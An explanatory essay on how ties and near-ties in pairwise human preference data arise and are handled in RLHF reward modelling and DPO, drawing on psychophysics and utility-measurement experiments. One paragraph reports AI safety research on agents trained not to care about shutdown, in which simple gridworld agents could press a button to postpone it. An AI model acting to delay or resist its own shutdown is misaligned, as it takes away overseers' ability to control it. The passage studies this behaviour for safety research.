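# Ties and indifference in human preference data for training AI systems

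## How comparisons become training data, and where ties arise

Many AI systems, especially chatbots, learn part of their behaviour from people who compare outputs. A person, called an annotator, reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Each judgement is a pairwise comparison. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons and adjust the system until it produces more answers like the ones annotators picked. This family of methods is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

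Annotators often see little or no difference between the two responses in a pair. For example, two polite replies may ask the same clarifying question in slightly different words. How such a pair appears in the training data depends on which options annotators can choose from and what the developers discard afterwards. Many datasets list a winner for these pairs, just as they do for pairs with a clear difference.

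### From prompt to stored label

HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") is a public collection of comparisons from Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how they built it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An annotator, usually a worker from an online marketplace, types a message and receives two responses, sometimes from two different language models and sometimes from the same one. The annotator picks the more helpful and honest response, and the conversation continues from there. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons. In a separate task, annotators tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. Each stored record contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

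Bai and colleagues also had annotators mark how strongly they preferred their choice. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, describes this scale as having eight points and no neutral middle. This makes each comparison a forced choice, meaning the annotator must pick one response and cannot report a tie. Bai and colleagues then dropped every comparison marked at the weakest strength and stored the rest as wins of equal weight. The data therefore excluded cases where an annotator saw almost no difference and marked the weakest preference, and it did not distinguish mild preferences from overwhelming ones.

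Other developers let annotators decline to pick a winner. Annotators for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators four labels: A, B, a tie for equally good responses, and a separate label for pairs in which both responses are bad or the annotator cannot judge. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had already separated "equal" from "cannot say" in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and let them answer that the clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. The researchers stored "equally good" as half a win for each clip and left the incomparable pairs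 out of the database.

Even when annotators can mark a tie, it may not reach the training stage. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces annotators' answers to chosen and rejected before training, whatever scale was used to collect them. Near-ties can also arise without any hesitation from the annotator, because two responses written by the same model can be nearly identical. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used a separate model to score both responses in each pair from public preference datasets, and concluded that some recorded decisions may be arbitrary or may concern near-identical responses.

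### From label to score

The records cover only responses that annotators saw, but training requires scores for new responses. A reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an extra final layer, provides these scores by outputting a single number for any prompt and response.

To get from wins to numbers, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If the responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that an annotator picks the first is e^(r₁) divided by e^(r₁) + e^(r₂). Dividing top and bottom by e^(r₁) leaves only the reward difference, Δ = r₁ − r₂:

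P(1 beats 2) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ))

When Δ = 0, e^(−Δ) equals 1 and the probability is 1/2. When Δ = 1, e^(−Δ) is about 0.37 and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because Δ stays the same. The formula covers only two outcomes, and their probabilities sum to 100%, which leaves no probability for a tie. Statisticians who wanted to model ties had to add a tie parameter.

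Training consists of finding the scores that make the recorded wins as probable as possible. In practice developers minimise a loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −log [1/(1 + e^(−Δ))],

where Δ is now the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. They average it over the dataset. The slope of this curve gives the force with which a single label drives the two scores apart, and it works out as one minus the predicted probability.

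| Δ (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Force on Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so a single label always pushes the model towards a wider gap, however similar the responses are. The gradient is also about ten times larger at Δ = 0 than at Δ = 3, so a pair the model cannot yet separate changes its parameters more than a pair it already ranks correctly. Two opposite labels on the same pair would cancel out at Δ = 0. The half-and-half label used by Christiano and colleagues would have the same effect, because it averages the losses for a win by each side, and that average is lowest at Δ = 0. In a dataset with one forced label per pair, only similar pairs with opposite labels can offset the push.

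Once the reward model is ready, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed, the language model's own probabilities can play the part of scores. Take the probability that the model in training gives a response, divide it by the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives it, take the logarithm and multiply by a constant β. The result is the response's implicit reward, and the loss is the same as before:

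Δ = β log [π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the frozen copy. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. Then Δ = 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14, which corresponds to a predicted probability of about 53% that the chosen response is preferred. This fairly large change in the model's output probabilities produces only a small reward difference.

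Each DPO step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward. At the start of training, the model being trained and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has Δ = 0. A near-tie therefore gets the same weight at that point as a pair with an obvious winner.

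### A near-tie with a recorded winner

In one pair from HH-RLHF, a user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine to get in shape. One response is "What kind of running are you interested in?" The other is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The dataset records the first as the winner.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, measured the strength of the preferences in this dataset. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, shuffling the order each time, and averaged each pair's Δ across the ten models. The running-routine pair has a mean strength of 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22, and they label it ambiguous. A pair in which one response refuses to give out a singer's home address and the other supplies it has a strength of 9.16. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With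 Ties*, reproduce the running-routine pair to argue that annotators should have a tie option.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an average score difference of 0.0027 means the recorded winner should win 50.07% of the time, an edge too small to confirm by asking people. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for the number of judgements needed to tell a choice probability from 50%: 2.63 divided by the square of its distance from one half, for a 90% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. This pair would need close to six million. Even the sign of the average means little, because the standard deviation is some eighty times the mean, so at least one of the ten reward models must have scored the rejected response higher.

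The annotator may plausibly have been indifferent between two such similar questions, in which case the dataset records a winner where there was a tie. Liu and colleagues come close to this reading when they write that pairs with a strength near zero can often count as ties. But the strength is calculated from ten trained reward models, which does not establish that the annotator was indifferent, and no one put the pair to the same annotator again, or to a hundred others. Reward models can fail to capture a difference that a person notices. Only the winning response mentions running, and an annotator may well have cared about that. If the filter worked as Bai and colleagues describe, this annotator must have marked a preference stronger than the weakest available for the pair to be in the dataset.

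The evidence on near-zero pairs as a group is somewhat better. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, relabel a validation set and compared its choices with the original ones. The two sets of labels matched for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, but for 54.4% of pairs with a strength near zero, which is little better than chance. The recorded winners in the near-zero group apparently carry very little information about which response is preferred. However, GPT-4 is also a model, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is an imperfect judge.

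Bai and colleagues also tested whether reward differences predict choices at the rate the formula implies. On comparisons held back from training, they compared how often annotators had chosen the higher-scoring response with 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). Models trained only on the helpfulness data matched the curve very well, and models trained on the full mixture were slightly under-confident. This is good support for using the scores in bulk, but weaker evidence about any one pair, because each point on the curve pools many different pairs, most of which one person judged once. Choices across a group of pairs can split evenly even if every annotator held a firm view.

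Second human judgements are rarer, and those that exist suggest that a single label is unreliable. When Anthropic's researchers relabelled about 320 HH-RLHF comparisons, they agreed with the original annotators around 63% of the time. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants rejudged 75 of their earlier comparisons after three days, without seeing their old answers, and preferred the same response in 68% of cases.

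### Three observations that need not coincide

Saying that the annotator of the running-routine pair had no preference requires deciding what counts as evidence. People who work with preference data tend to confuse three kinds. A 50% choice frequency means that a person chooses each response half the time over repeated comparisons of the same pair. An unnoticed difference is one that falls below the person's indifference threshold, the size a difference must exceed before they report a preference. A declared tie is an explicit answer that neither response is better.

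Experiments on perception gave early reason to doubt that all three pick out the same pairs. People shown an extremely dim light in the top or bottom half of a screen may honestly say that they saw nothing. When they are required to name a half anyway, they can be right far more often than chance. An experimenter who accepted "I saw nothing" as the answer would miss this sensitivity.

Choice frequencies can also fail to show whether an annotator noticed a difference. An annotator who notices none may click the left-hand response every time, which gives that response a choice frequency of 100% as long as the order stays fixed. Another may clearly see that one response is warmer and the other more precise, yet pick each half the time.

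Aggregate data raise the same difficulty. Lee analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots and may declare a tie. He calls two chatbots a near-tie when their shares of the votes are close to 50%, but he computes those shares after discarding every declared tie. He finds that declared ties concentrate among closely matched chatbots, but a pair can also draw many declared ties without being a near-tie. Suppose that out of 100 visitors, 60 declare a tie, 30 prefer chatbot A and 10 prefer chatbot B. Most visitors judged neither chatbot better, but A's share of the remaining votes is 75%, so the pair is not a near-tie by Lee's definition.

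## Indifference as choosing each option half the time

The choice-frequency criterion treats a person as indifferent between two options if they choose each one half the time. The experimenter only has to repeat the question and count the answers, so the person doesn't have to describe their feelings or press a tie button.

The idea came from the study of perception. In the 1920s the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone had people compare the same two stimuli repeatedly, such as two lights, and stressed that their judgments fluctuate. He used this fluctuation as a measurement, counting a light as brighter for a person if that person called it brighter more than half the time. Two decades later, a statistician and a psychology student at Harvard applied the same rule to money.

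### Bets that people accept half the time

Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, measured how much people value different sums of money. They relied on expected utility theory, in which a person gives every outcome a value (its utility), weights it by its probability, and picks the option with the highest total. To measure utility this way, an experimenter has to find a bet that a person considers exactly as good as not betting. Such indifference is hard to observe. In *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, a history of the experiment, Moscati asks whether an indifferent person would dither, and for how long. Mosteller and Nogee followed Thurstone and called a person indifferent between two options when the person chose each in half of the presentations.

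Ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard took part between February and May 1949. The experimenters gave each of them a dollar at the start of every session. Participants saw a hand of poker dice, such as 66431, and a prize. They could decline the bet or roll five dice to try to beat the hand. They won the prize if they beat it and lost five cents if they didn't. The experimenters told them the odds for every hand and offered prizes from 2.5 cents to $5.07.

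Mosteller and Nogee kept the odds of each hand fixed and varied the prize, because most people are more familiar with money than with probabilities. For each hand, they looked for the prize at which a subject accepted the bet half the time. Suppose a subject accepts 20% of offers when the prize is 9 cents and 70% when it is 11 cents. A straight line between those two results crosses 50% at 10.2 cents, which is the subject's indifference point for that hand.

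The indifference point then gives a utility. Mosteller and Nogee set the utility of no change at 0 and the utility of losing five cents at −1. If the chance of winning is p and the prize is M, a person who is indifferent between betting and declining satisfies

p × u(M) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 0, so u(M) = (1 − p)/p.

A subject could beat one of the hands about 33.2% of the time, so u(M) is about 2. Winning 10.2 cents therefore matters twice as much to our imaginary subject as losing five cents. Seven hands, with chances of winning from 67% down to 1%, gave seven points on each person's utility curve.

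Mosteller and Nogee could draw a curve for every subject except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. The method requires acceptance to rise with the prize. If acceptance rises and falls instead, the curve can cross 50% several times or not at all, so there is no single indifference point. The other subjects were also less consistent than expected utility theory assumed, and Mosteller and Nogee concluded that preference comes in degrees. When they used the curves to predict choices in more complicated bets, the predictions went in the right direction but were less accurate than they had hoped.

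### The postulate behind the 50% mark

Counting choices reveals indifference only if choice frequencies follow preferences. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, wrote this assumption out and credited it to Gustav Fechner, the nineteenth-century founder of psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. For a given person, option A has a larger expected utility than option B if and only if, when forced to choose, the person is more likely to pick A than B. The 50% mark follows in one step. If neither option has the larger expected utility, then neither is the likelier choice, and since the two probabilities add up to one, each must be 1/2. (People who write about "Fechner's postulate" today usually mean something else, as Dzhafarov and Colonius note: the claim that all just-noticeable differences feel equally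 large.)

Equating indifference with choosing each option half the time works only for forced choices. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, Davidson and Marschak (1958) assumed that the probabilities of choosing each of the two options add up to one, and they tried to make this true by insisting on an answer. They remarked that an experimenter could exclude a subject who refused instead of rejecting the theory. No one refused in their own experiment, where they described every subject as "docile".

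Davidson, a philosopher, and Marschak, an economist, started from the fact that people given the same options twice do not always choose the same way. Theories of the time had no place for this, and they listed five ways to respond:

1. Keep the theory as a standard of rational choice, and treat every inconsistency as the person's mistake.
2. Keep the theory as a description of behaviour, and deny that the person really faced the same options twice. A dollar now and a dollar in ten minutes may be different things.
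3. Treat every inconsistency as indifference. Someone who picks a over b and soon afterwards b over a is indifferent between them, and someone who picks a over b, b over c and c over a is indifferent among all three.
4. Define preference and indifference by the probability of choice, as Mosteller and Nogee did, and leave the axioms of the theory alone.
5. Write the probabilities into the axioms and use them to measure utility.

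Davidson and Marschak defined preference and indifference in terms of P(a,b), the probability that a person forced to choose between a and b picks a. A person absolutely prefers a to b if P(a,b) = 1, stochastically prefers a to b if P(a,b) is between 1/2 and 1, and is stochastically indifferent between them if P(a,b) = 1/2. They used "indifferent" only in this last sense.

They then asked when choice probabilities can measure differences in utility, so that a higher probability always means a larger difference. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of this idea, because it ties each choice probability to one reward difference. The idea fails where people are perfectly consistent. Everybody picks six cents over five cents every time, and a large sum over nothing every time. Since both probabilities are 1, the two differences in utility would have to be equal, but the second is clearly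 larger. Choice frequencies can therefore measure how far apart two options are only when people sometimes choose inconsistently between them.

Their theory also gives experimenters a way to check a suspected tie. If P(a,b) is at least 1/2, then a must be chosen over any third option c at least as often as b is. When P(a,b) is exactly 1/2, this holds in both directions, so a and b must be chosen over c equally often. Suppose an annotator splits evenly between replies A and B, but picks A over a third reply in 80% of repeats and B over the same reply in 55%. No set of scores, one per reply, can reproduce all three frequencies, and the even split between A and B does not mean that the annotator treats them as interchangeable.

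### When any reversal counts as indifference

Treating every inconsistency as indifference is simpler than estimating a probability, because two conflicting answers are enough to count someone as indifferent. Davidson and Marschak thought this rule would make indifference "all-pervasive" in practice, and some arithmetic supports their view.

For a pair with a reward difference of 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that an annotator picks the better response 73% of the time. If the annotator judges the pair twice, the two answers differ with probability 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 39%. After ten judgements, the chance of at least one reversal is 96%. If the annotator picks the better response 95% of the time, that chance is 40% after ten judgements and over 99% after a hundred. Treating any reversal as a tie therefore makes the result depend on the number of repeats. With enough repeats every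 pair would count as a tie, because under the Bradley–Terry formula no finite reward difference gives a probability of exactly 1. Under the 50% rule, more repeats bring the estimate closer to the annotator's actual choice probability.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) revive a version of the stricter rule for AI safety research. They want to build artificial agents that do not care when people shut them down. They define an agent as preferring X to Y only if it would choose X every time, and as lacking a preference if it would choose stochastically between them, whatever the proportions. They add that this matches how we talk about people, since we are inclined to think that someone who chooses X over Y 60% of the time lacks a preference. Davidson and Marschak would say that the same person stochastically prefers X. The disagreement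 matters for training because a 60% choice frequency corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41 under the Bradley–Terry formula, while a tie corresponds to 0.

The strict definition is easier to defend for Thornley and colleagues' purpose than for interpreting annotators. They need a pattern of behaviour from an agent, and they say that their talk of preferences is only about behaviour. They trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button postponed shutdown. A programmer can read the probability of each move directly from such an agent, but researchers have to estimate a human annotator's probability of choosing each option, and some of the variation comes from slips. An annotator who misclicks once in fifty comparisons would have no preferences under the strict definition.

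Even in their experiments, an agent counts as most neutral when it chooses each option half the time. They measure neutrality between an early and a late shutdown by the Shannon entropy of the agent's choices, a standard measure of unpredictability. Entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit when the choices split 50–50, and falls to 0.97 bits at 60–40 and 0.47 bits at 90–10.

### Ways of finding the point

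Mosteller and Nogee's approach generalises into what psychologists call a psychometric curve, which plots how often a person makes a given choice against the size of the thing that varies. The curve usually has the shape of a stretched S, and a common formula for it is

P(accept) = 1/(1 + e^(−(x − m)/s)),

where x is the prize, m is the prize at which the person accepts half the time, and s describes how gradually acceptance rises. For the imaginary subject who accepted 20% of offers at 9 cents and 70% at 11 cents, m comes out at 10.2 cents and s at 0.9 cents. With more prizes, a computer finds the values of m and s that make all the recorded answers most probable. Answers at neighbouring prizes then help to locate the same point, so the experimenter does not have to offer 10.2 cents, or even be able to.

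In a staircase procedure, each answer determines the next question. The experimenter lowers the prize by a cent after every acceptance and raises it by a cent after every refusal, so the offers tend to move toward the value at which acceptance and refusal are equally likely, then fluctuate around it. The experimenter estimates this value by averaging the prizes at which the sequence changed direction. If the rule instead requires two acceptances in a row to lower the prize, the sequence settles where the probability of two acceptances is 1/2. The acceptance rate there is about 71%, rather than the 50% that defines indifference under the choice-frequency criterion.

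Some experimenters have defined indifference more loosely than as an even split. *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling* defines a subject's indifference point as the value at which the subject shifts back and forth between the options and no longer consistently picks one. Someone who picks one option 70% of the time also shifts back and forth, so this definition can fit a range of values.

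Experimenters can also let the person change one numerical attribute of an option until it is as good as the other, a method that *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) describes as "indifference adjustments". Suppose phone A runs two hours longer than phone B, and a buyer says that B would be just as attractive if it cost £30 less. That one answer shows that the buyer values two hours of battery life at £30, which would take many pairwise comparisons to work out. Burnat cites an experiment with 83 roofing professionals in which adjustments took only about 15% more time and effort than choices between pairs. However, the person must already know what "equally good" means, and the 50% rule was attractive because it didn't require this.

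A pairwise comparison gives the most information about a person's indifference point, m, when the person is nearly indifferent. Under the curve above, the information that one answer gives about m is proportional to P × (1 − P), which is 0.25 when the person accepts half the time and 0.09 when the person accepts 90% of the time. Burnat also argues that a comparison carries almost no information when the person is nearly indifferent, which is right about the overall scale of the person's utilities but wrong about m. Burnat's own algorithm favors close calls, choosing the pairs on which its current estimates of the person's preferences split most evenly.

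### Price lists and the single switching point

Economists often put the whole series of offers on one page. In a multiple price list, the left-hand option is the same in every row, such as a lottery paying $20 or nothing with equal chances, and the right-hand option is a sum of money that grows from row to row. People typically choose the lottery in the top rows and the money further down. The experimenter takes the indifference point to be midway between the sum in the last row where the person chose the lottery and the sum in the first row where they chose the money. People answer each row only once, which avoids a great deal of repetition but assumes that each person has one switching point and reveals it on the first attempt.

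Some researchers build that assumption into the interface. In *I Choose For You*, an experiment on how people choose on behalf of others, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) designed their lists so that a click on the left-hand option in one row also selected the left-hand option in every row above and the right-hand option in every row below. Participants could revise their switching point before submitting, but could not have more than one. This design records a single switching point for everyone, including people who would have wavered over half the list.

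When the interface lets people answer row by row, some switch back and forth. *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation* treats multiple switching, along with never switching, as a sign of high error rates. Agranov and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ranges of Randomization*, offer evidence that error does not fully explain multiple switching. They gave students at the University of California, Irvine, ordinary price lists and a modified version in which people could set the odds of getting each option by picking a number from 0 to 10 in each row. Picking 0 or 10 gave one of the options for certain, 5 gave each a 50% chance, and 3 gave them chances of 30% and 70%.

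According to expected utility theory, people should mix in at most one row, the one where they are exactly indifferent, because mixing in any other row gives up some chance of the better option. Of the 148 students in the analysis, about three-quarters mixed in more than one row on at least two of the three modified lists, and 21% never did. For the lottery over $20 or nothing, students who mixed did so on average for sums from $5.30 to $11.90, or about 9 of the 19 rows. On average, they gave each option at least a 40% chance in more than four rows.

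People near indifference may answer carelessly, and a careless answer on this list can look like deliberate mixing. Agranov and Ortoleva reply that the numbers people entered mostly changed in a steady sequence down the list, which random slips in individual rows would have disrupted. They concede that some noise remains, but add that noise should fade as one option becomes clearly better, yet people mixed over very wide ranges. This is a persuasive argument that noise alone does not explain the width of the ranges, but it does not explain why people mix. Some may prefer a mixture, and others may not know how to rank the options and leave the choice to chance.

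Either explanation makes a 50% choice frequency harder to interpret, since a person may split their choices on purpose. It also casts doubt on the single switching point taken from an ordinary list. Among students who mixed and had switched only once on the ordinary version of the lottery list, the switching point fell inside their own mixing range in 82% of cases. It was therefore a reasonable summary of where the range lay, but it didn't show that the range was several dollars wide. Of the 51 students who switched more than once on an ordinary list, 45 also mixed over several rows on a modified one, which suggests that multiple switching is not only carelessness.

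### What to adjust when the options are texts

All of these methods require a quantity that the experimenter can adjust, such as the prize in a bet. Two chatbot replies to the same request offer no comparable quantity to adjust. Length is easy to measure, but a longer reply usually contains more information and may also have a different tone. An experimenter could insert factual errors into the better reply until annotators chose each reply half the time, then use the number of errors as a measure of its original advantage. That number would depend on which errors the experimenter inserted, because a wrong date and a wrong drug dose are not equally serious.

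Money is a more natural measure. An experimenter could pay annotators a bonus for picking reply B and raise it until they picked B half the time. But the bonus would go to the annotators, while the replies are for somebody else to read. Agranov and colleagues measured this kind of trade-off by having participants choose between money for themselves and a lottery for another person, and a substantial fraction were selfish. A selfish annotator would take the smallest bonus however bad reply B was, so the indifference point would depend on the annotator's generosity as well as the quality of the text.

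One could also plot an annotator's choices on many pairs against the reward difference a reward model assigns to each pair, and fit a psychometric curve. But those differences would contain all the reward model's errors, and the curve, like the pooled one from Bai and colleagues, would not show whether any particular pair is a tie.

An early experiment suggests that preferences can be hard to measure when the options can't be adjusted in small steps. In 1955 Davidson and the philosopher Patrick Suppes tried to measure how much seven music students at Stanford valued various classical records, using bets with records as prizes. The students made so many circular choices that it was difficult even to rank the records. According to Moscati, this was probably because most students found the records too similar. Pairs of replies from the same language model may well pose the same problem.

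Burnat suggests that richer questions, similar to indifference adjustments, could reduce the amount of annotation that RLHF needs. The evidence comes from simulated decision-makers with simple numerical goals, and applying the method to texts would require knowing what to adjust in a text. Without knowing that, an experimenter who wants to find out whether an annotator is indifferent between two replies has to show the same pair repeatedly.

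### How many repeats it takes

If an annotator judges a pair ten times and picks each response five times, that is only weak evidence of indifference. The 95% confidence interval for the probability of choosing the first response runs from about 19% to 81%. At 19%, the annotator would pick the first response five or more times in only 2.5% of experiments, and at 81% they would pick it five or fewer times equally rarely. In the Bradley–Terry model, this interval corresponds to a reward difference between about −1.5 and 1.5. An annotator with a true probability of 50% produces an exact five–five split 25% of the time, and one with a true probability of 60% does so 20% of the time, so the split is little help in telling them apart.

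More repeats narrow the interval slowly, since halving its width takes four times as many judgements. Fifty choices out of 100 give an interval from 40% to 60%, and 500 out of 1,000 give one from 47% to 53%.

Smaller departures from 50% take more repeats to detect. The table gives the approximate number of repeats needed for an 80% chance of detection (the "power" of the test) at the 5% significance level.

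| True choice probability | Reward difference (Δ) | Repeats needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 19,600 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 780 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 190 |
| 73% | 1.00 | 34 |

The figure for 55% comes from dividing the sum of two margins by the distance between the hypotheses and squaring the result:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))/0.05]² ≈ 780

The 1.96 sets the false positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Lee's rule of thumb from the previous section gives about 1,050 repeats for the same difference because it uses 90% power. At thirty seconds per judgement, one annotator would need six and a half hours to complete 780 repeats of a single pair.

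### Why indifference needs a tolerance band

Even a large sample cannot establish that a choice probability is exactly 50%. When a test fails to reject 50%, the reason is often that there are too few data. With ten repeats, the usual test rejects 50% only if the annotator picks the same response at least nine times. If an annotator has a 70% chance of picking the first response each time, the test misses this preference about 85% of the time. A researcher who counted every non-significant result as a tie would therefore find more ties when there were less data.

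To support a claim of indifference, the researcher must first choose a tolerance band, a range around 50% within which differences are too small to matter, such as 45% to 55%. An equivalence test then assumes that the true probability lies outside this band, and the researcher may declare indifference only if the data rule out both values below 45% and values above 55%. With a 5% error rate on each side, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the band.

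Even if an annotator splits exactly evenly, the interval needs about 270 repeats to fit between 45% and 55%. If the true probability is 50%, the researcher needs about 860 repeats for an 80% chance that the interval fits. Widening the band to between 40% and 60% reduces the 860 to about 215, but it means treating reward differences of up to 0.41 as ties.

The same data can show both that an annotator's choices differ from 50%, by an ordinary significance test, and that the difference is negligible, by an equivalence test. If an annotator picked one response 53% of the time in 5,000 repeats, the result would differ significantly from 50%, yet the 90% interval, from about 52% to 54%, would lie well inside the 45–55% band. The annotator would have a detectable preference that is too weak to matter by the researcher's standard. No formula sets the width of the band, because it depends on how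 the result will be used. A developer choosing which of two nearly identical models to release may need a narrower band than one cleaning a training set.

An experimenter needs far fewer choices from the subject when one of the options can be adjusted. On the imaginary subject's curve for the dice bet, acceptance rises from 45% to 55% as the prize increases by about a third of a cent. A hundred offers at well-chosen prizes would locate the 50% point to within about 0.2 cents (one standard error), so the experimenter could say with some confidence that the subject is close to indifferent at 10 cents. When the same two texts are compared repeatedly, there are no responses at neighbouring values to help with the estimate.

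### People remember their earlier answers

These calculations assume that every repeat is a fresh judgement. Annotators may recognise a pair and repeat their earlier answer to look consistent or save time. An indifferent annotator who picked the first response on a whim could then pick it ten times out of ten and appear to have an absolute preference. Others may deliberately alternate because it seems fair, producing splits more even than chance would usually produce.

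Repeated judgements give less information the more often annotators copy answers they remember. Suppose an annotator copies their previous answer half the time and judges afresh otherwise. The expected choice frequency stays the same, but the estimate is only as precise as one from a third as many independent judgements, so about 2,340 repeats are needed to match 780 independent ones. If the annotator always copies, the repeats add no information to the first answer.

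Experimenters can reduce the effect of memory by spreading repeats over several days, mixing them with other pairs and changing which response appears on the left. Changing sides also helps offset a habit of favouring one side. To check whether memory still affects the answers, experimenters can test whether each answer predicts the next one better than the overall frequency does. These precautions make the criterion usable for bets, where an offer of 9 cents looks much like one of 11 cents. Repeats of a memorable text are harder to disguise, and rewording the text changes the option being judged.

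Long gaps between repeats also mean few repeats, and two or three answers per pair give little information about ties. For example, if we ignore the scale's middle option, the 68% repeat rate from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could arise in at least two ways. Every pair could have a choice probability of 80%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or 64% of the pairs could be perfect ties, with people always choosing the same option in the rest. A third answer for each pair would not distinguish these possibilities, because all three answers would agree 52% of the time in both. Four answers would distinguish them, because a two–two split would occur in about 15% of pairs in the first case and 24% in the second. All four answers would have to come from the same person, since an even split across four people can come from firm and opposite views.

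### Exact equality has probability zero

A more theoretical objection starts from random utility models, the usual explanation of why choices vary. In these models an option's value to a person on a given occasion is a fixed part plus a random part, and the person picks whichever option has the higher total at that moment:

choose 1 if r₁ + ε₁ > r₂ + ε₂

If the random parts ε₁ and ε₂ independently follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the exact probability of choosing the first option. But when the random parts vary continuously, the two totals are equal with probability zero, so the person strictly prefers one of the options on every occasion. A critic could say that the models therefore leave no room for indifference.

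The choice-frequency criterion still applies here because it concerns the fixed parts. If r₁ = r₂, each option is ahead half the time, although the person is never torn on any one occasion. It is debatable whether this should be called "indifference", because someone whose taste swings between two strong preferences would meet the criterion as well as someone who cares about neither option, and counting choices does not distinguish them.

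The critic can also argue that if the fixed parts vary continuously from text to text, no two different texts in a dataset will have exactly equal scores, so no pair will have a choice probability of exactly 50%. The Davidson–Marschak definition would then apply only to an option paired with itself. Davidson and Marschak included that case for formal convenience and gave it no empirical meaning.

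The objection is correct about exact equality, which is another reason to use a tolerance band. Suppose the reward differences in a dataset follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The probability of a difference of exactly 0 is zero, but about 8% of pairs fall between −0.2 and 0.2, which corresponds to choice probabilities between 45% and 55%. The objection also does not affect Mosteller and Nogee's procedure. If the acceptance rate rises smoothly from below 50% to above it as the prize grows, it must equal 50% at some prize, even if no combination of coins adds up to that amount.

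## Indifference as a difference too small to notice

Under the choice-frequency criterion, two options tie only when a person's scores for them are equal or nearly equal. Under another view, the scores can differ, and the options tie because the person can't perceive the difference. For example, two bags of rice may differ by a few grains and still feel equally heavy.

In the nineteenth century, the German anatomist Ernst Weber had people lift weights to study the smallest change they could notice, which psychologists call the just-noticeable difference. Because the same person notices a given change on some trials and misses it on others, experimenters usually report the change that the person notices half the time. For many senses, the just-noticeable difference is a roughly constant proportion of the starting value. Someone who needs two extra grams to notice a change in a 100-gram weight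 would need about twenty for a one-kilogram weight.

### A row of coffee cups

Economists generally assumed that indifference is transitive, meaning that if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. Their indifference curves, which join all the combinations of goods that a person likes equally, depend on this assumption. Luce objected in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) that transitivity requires people to detect every difference in utility, however small, which they can't.

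*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) reproduces his best-known example, in which a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups of coffee, ranging from one cube of sugar to five, and each cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. Nobody can taste a difference of a hundredth of a cube, so the person is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but still prefers the first cup to the last.

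Suppose each extra cube lowers the person's enjoyment by one unit, and the person reports a preference only when two cups differ by more than half a unit. Cup A has 1 cube, cup B has 1.4 and cup C has 1.8. A and B differ by 0.4 units, as do B and C, so both pairs tie. But A and C differ by 0.8 units, so the person prefers A.

Luce called preferences with this structure a semiorder. The person prefers A to B exactly when

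u(A) > u(B) + δ,

where u is the person's utility and δ is the indifference threshold. If neither option leads by more than δ, they tie. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that preferences over a finite set of options fit this formula whenever they meet three conditions:

- Nobody prefers an option to itself.
- If a person prefers A to B and C to D, they also prefer A to D or C to B.
- If a person prefers A to B and B to C, then any fourth option D either loses to A or beats C.

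The last condition holds because A must be more than two thresholds above C, so D cannot be within one threshold of both.

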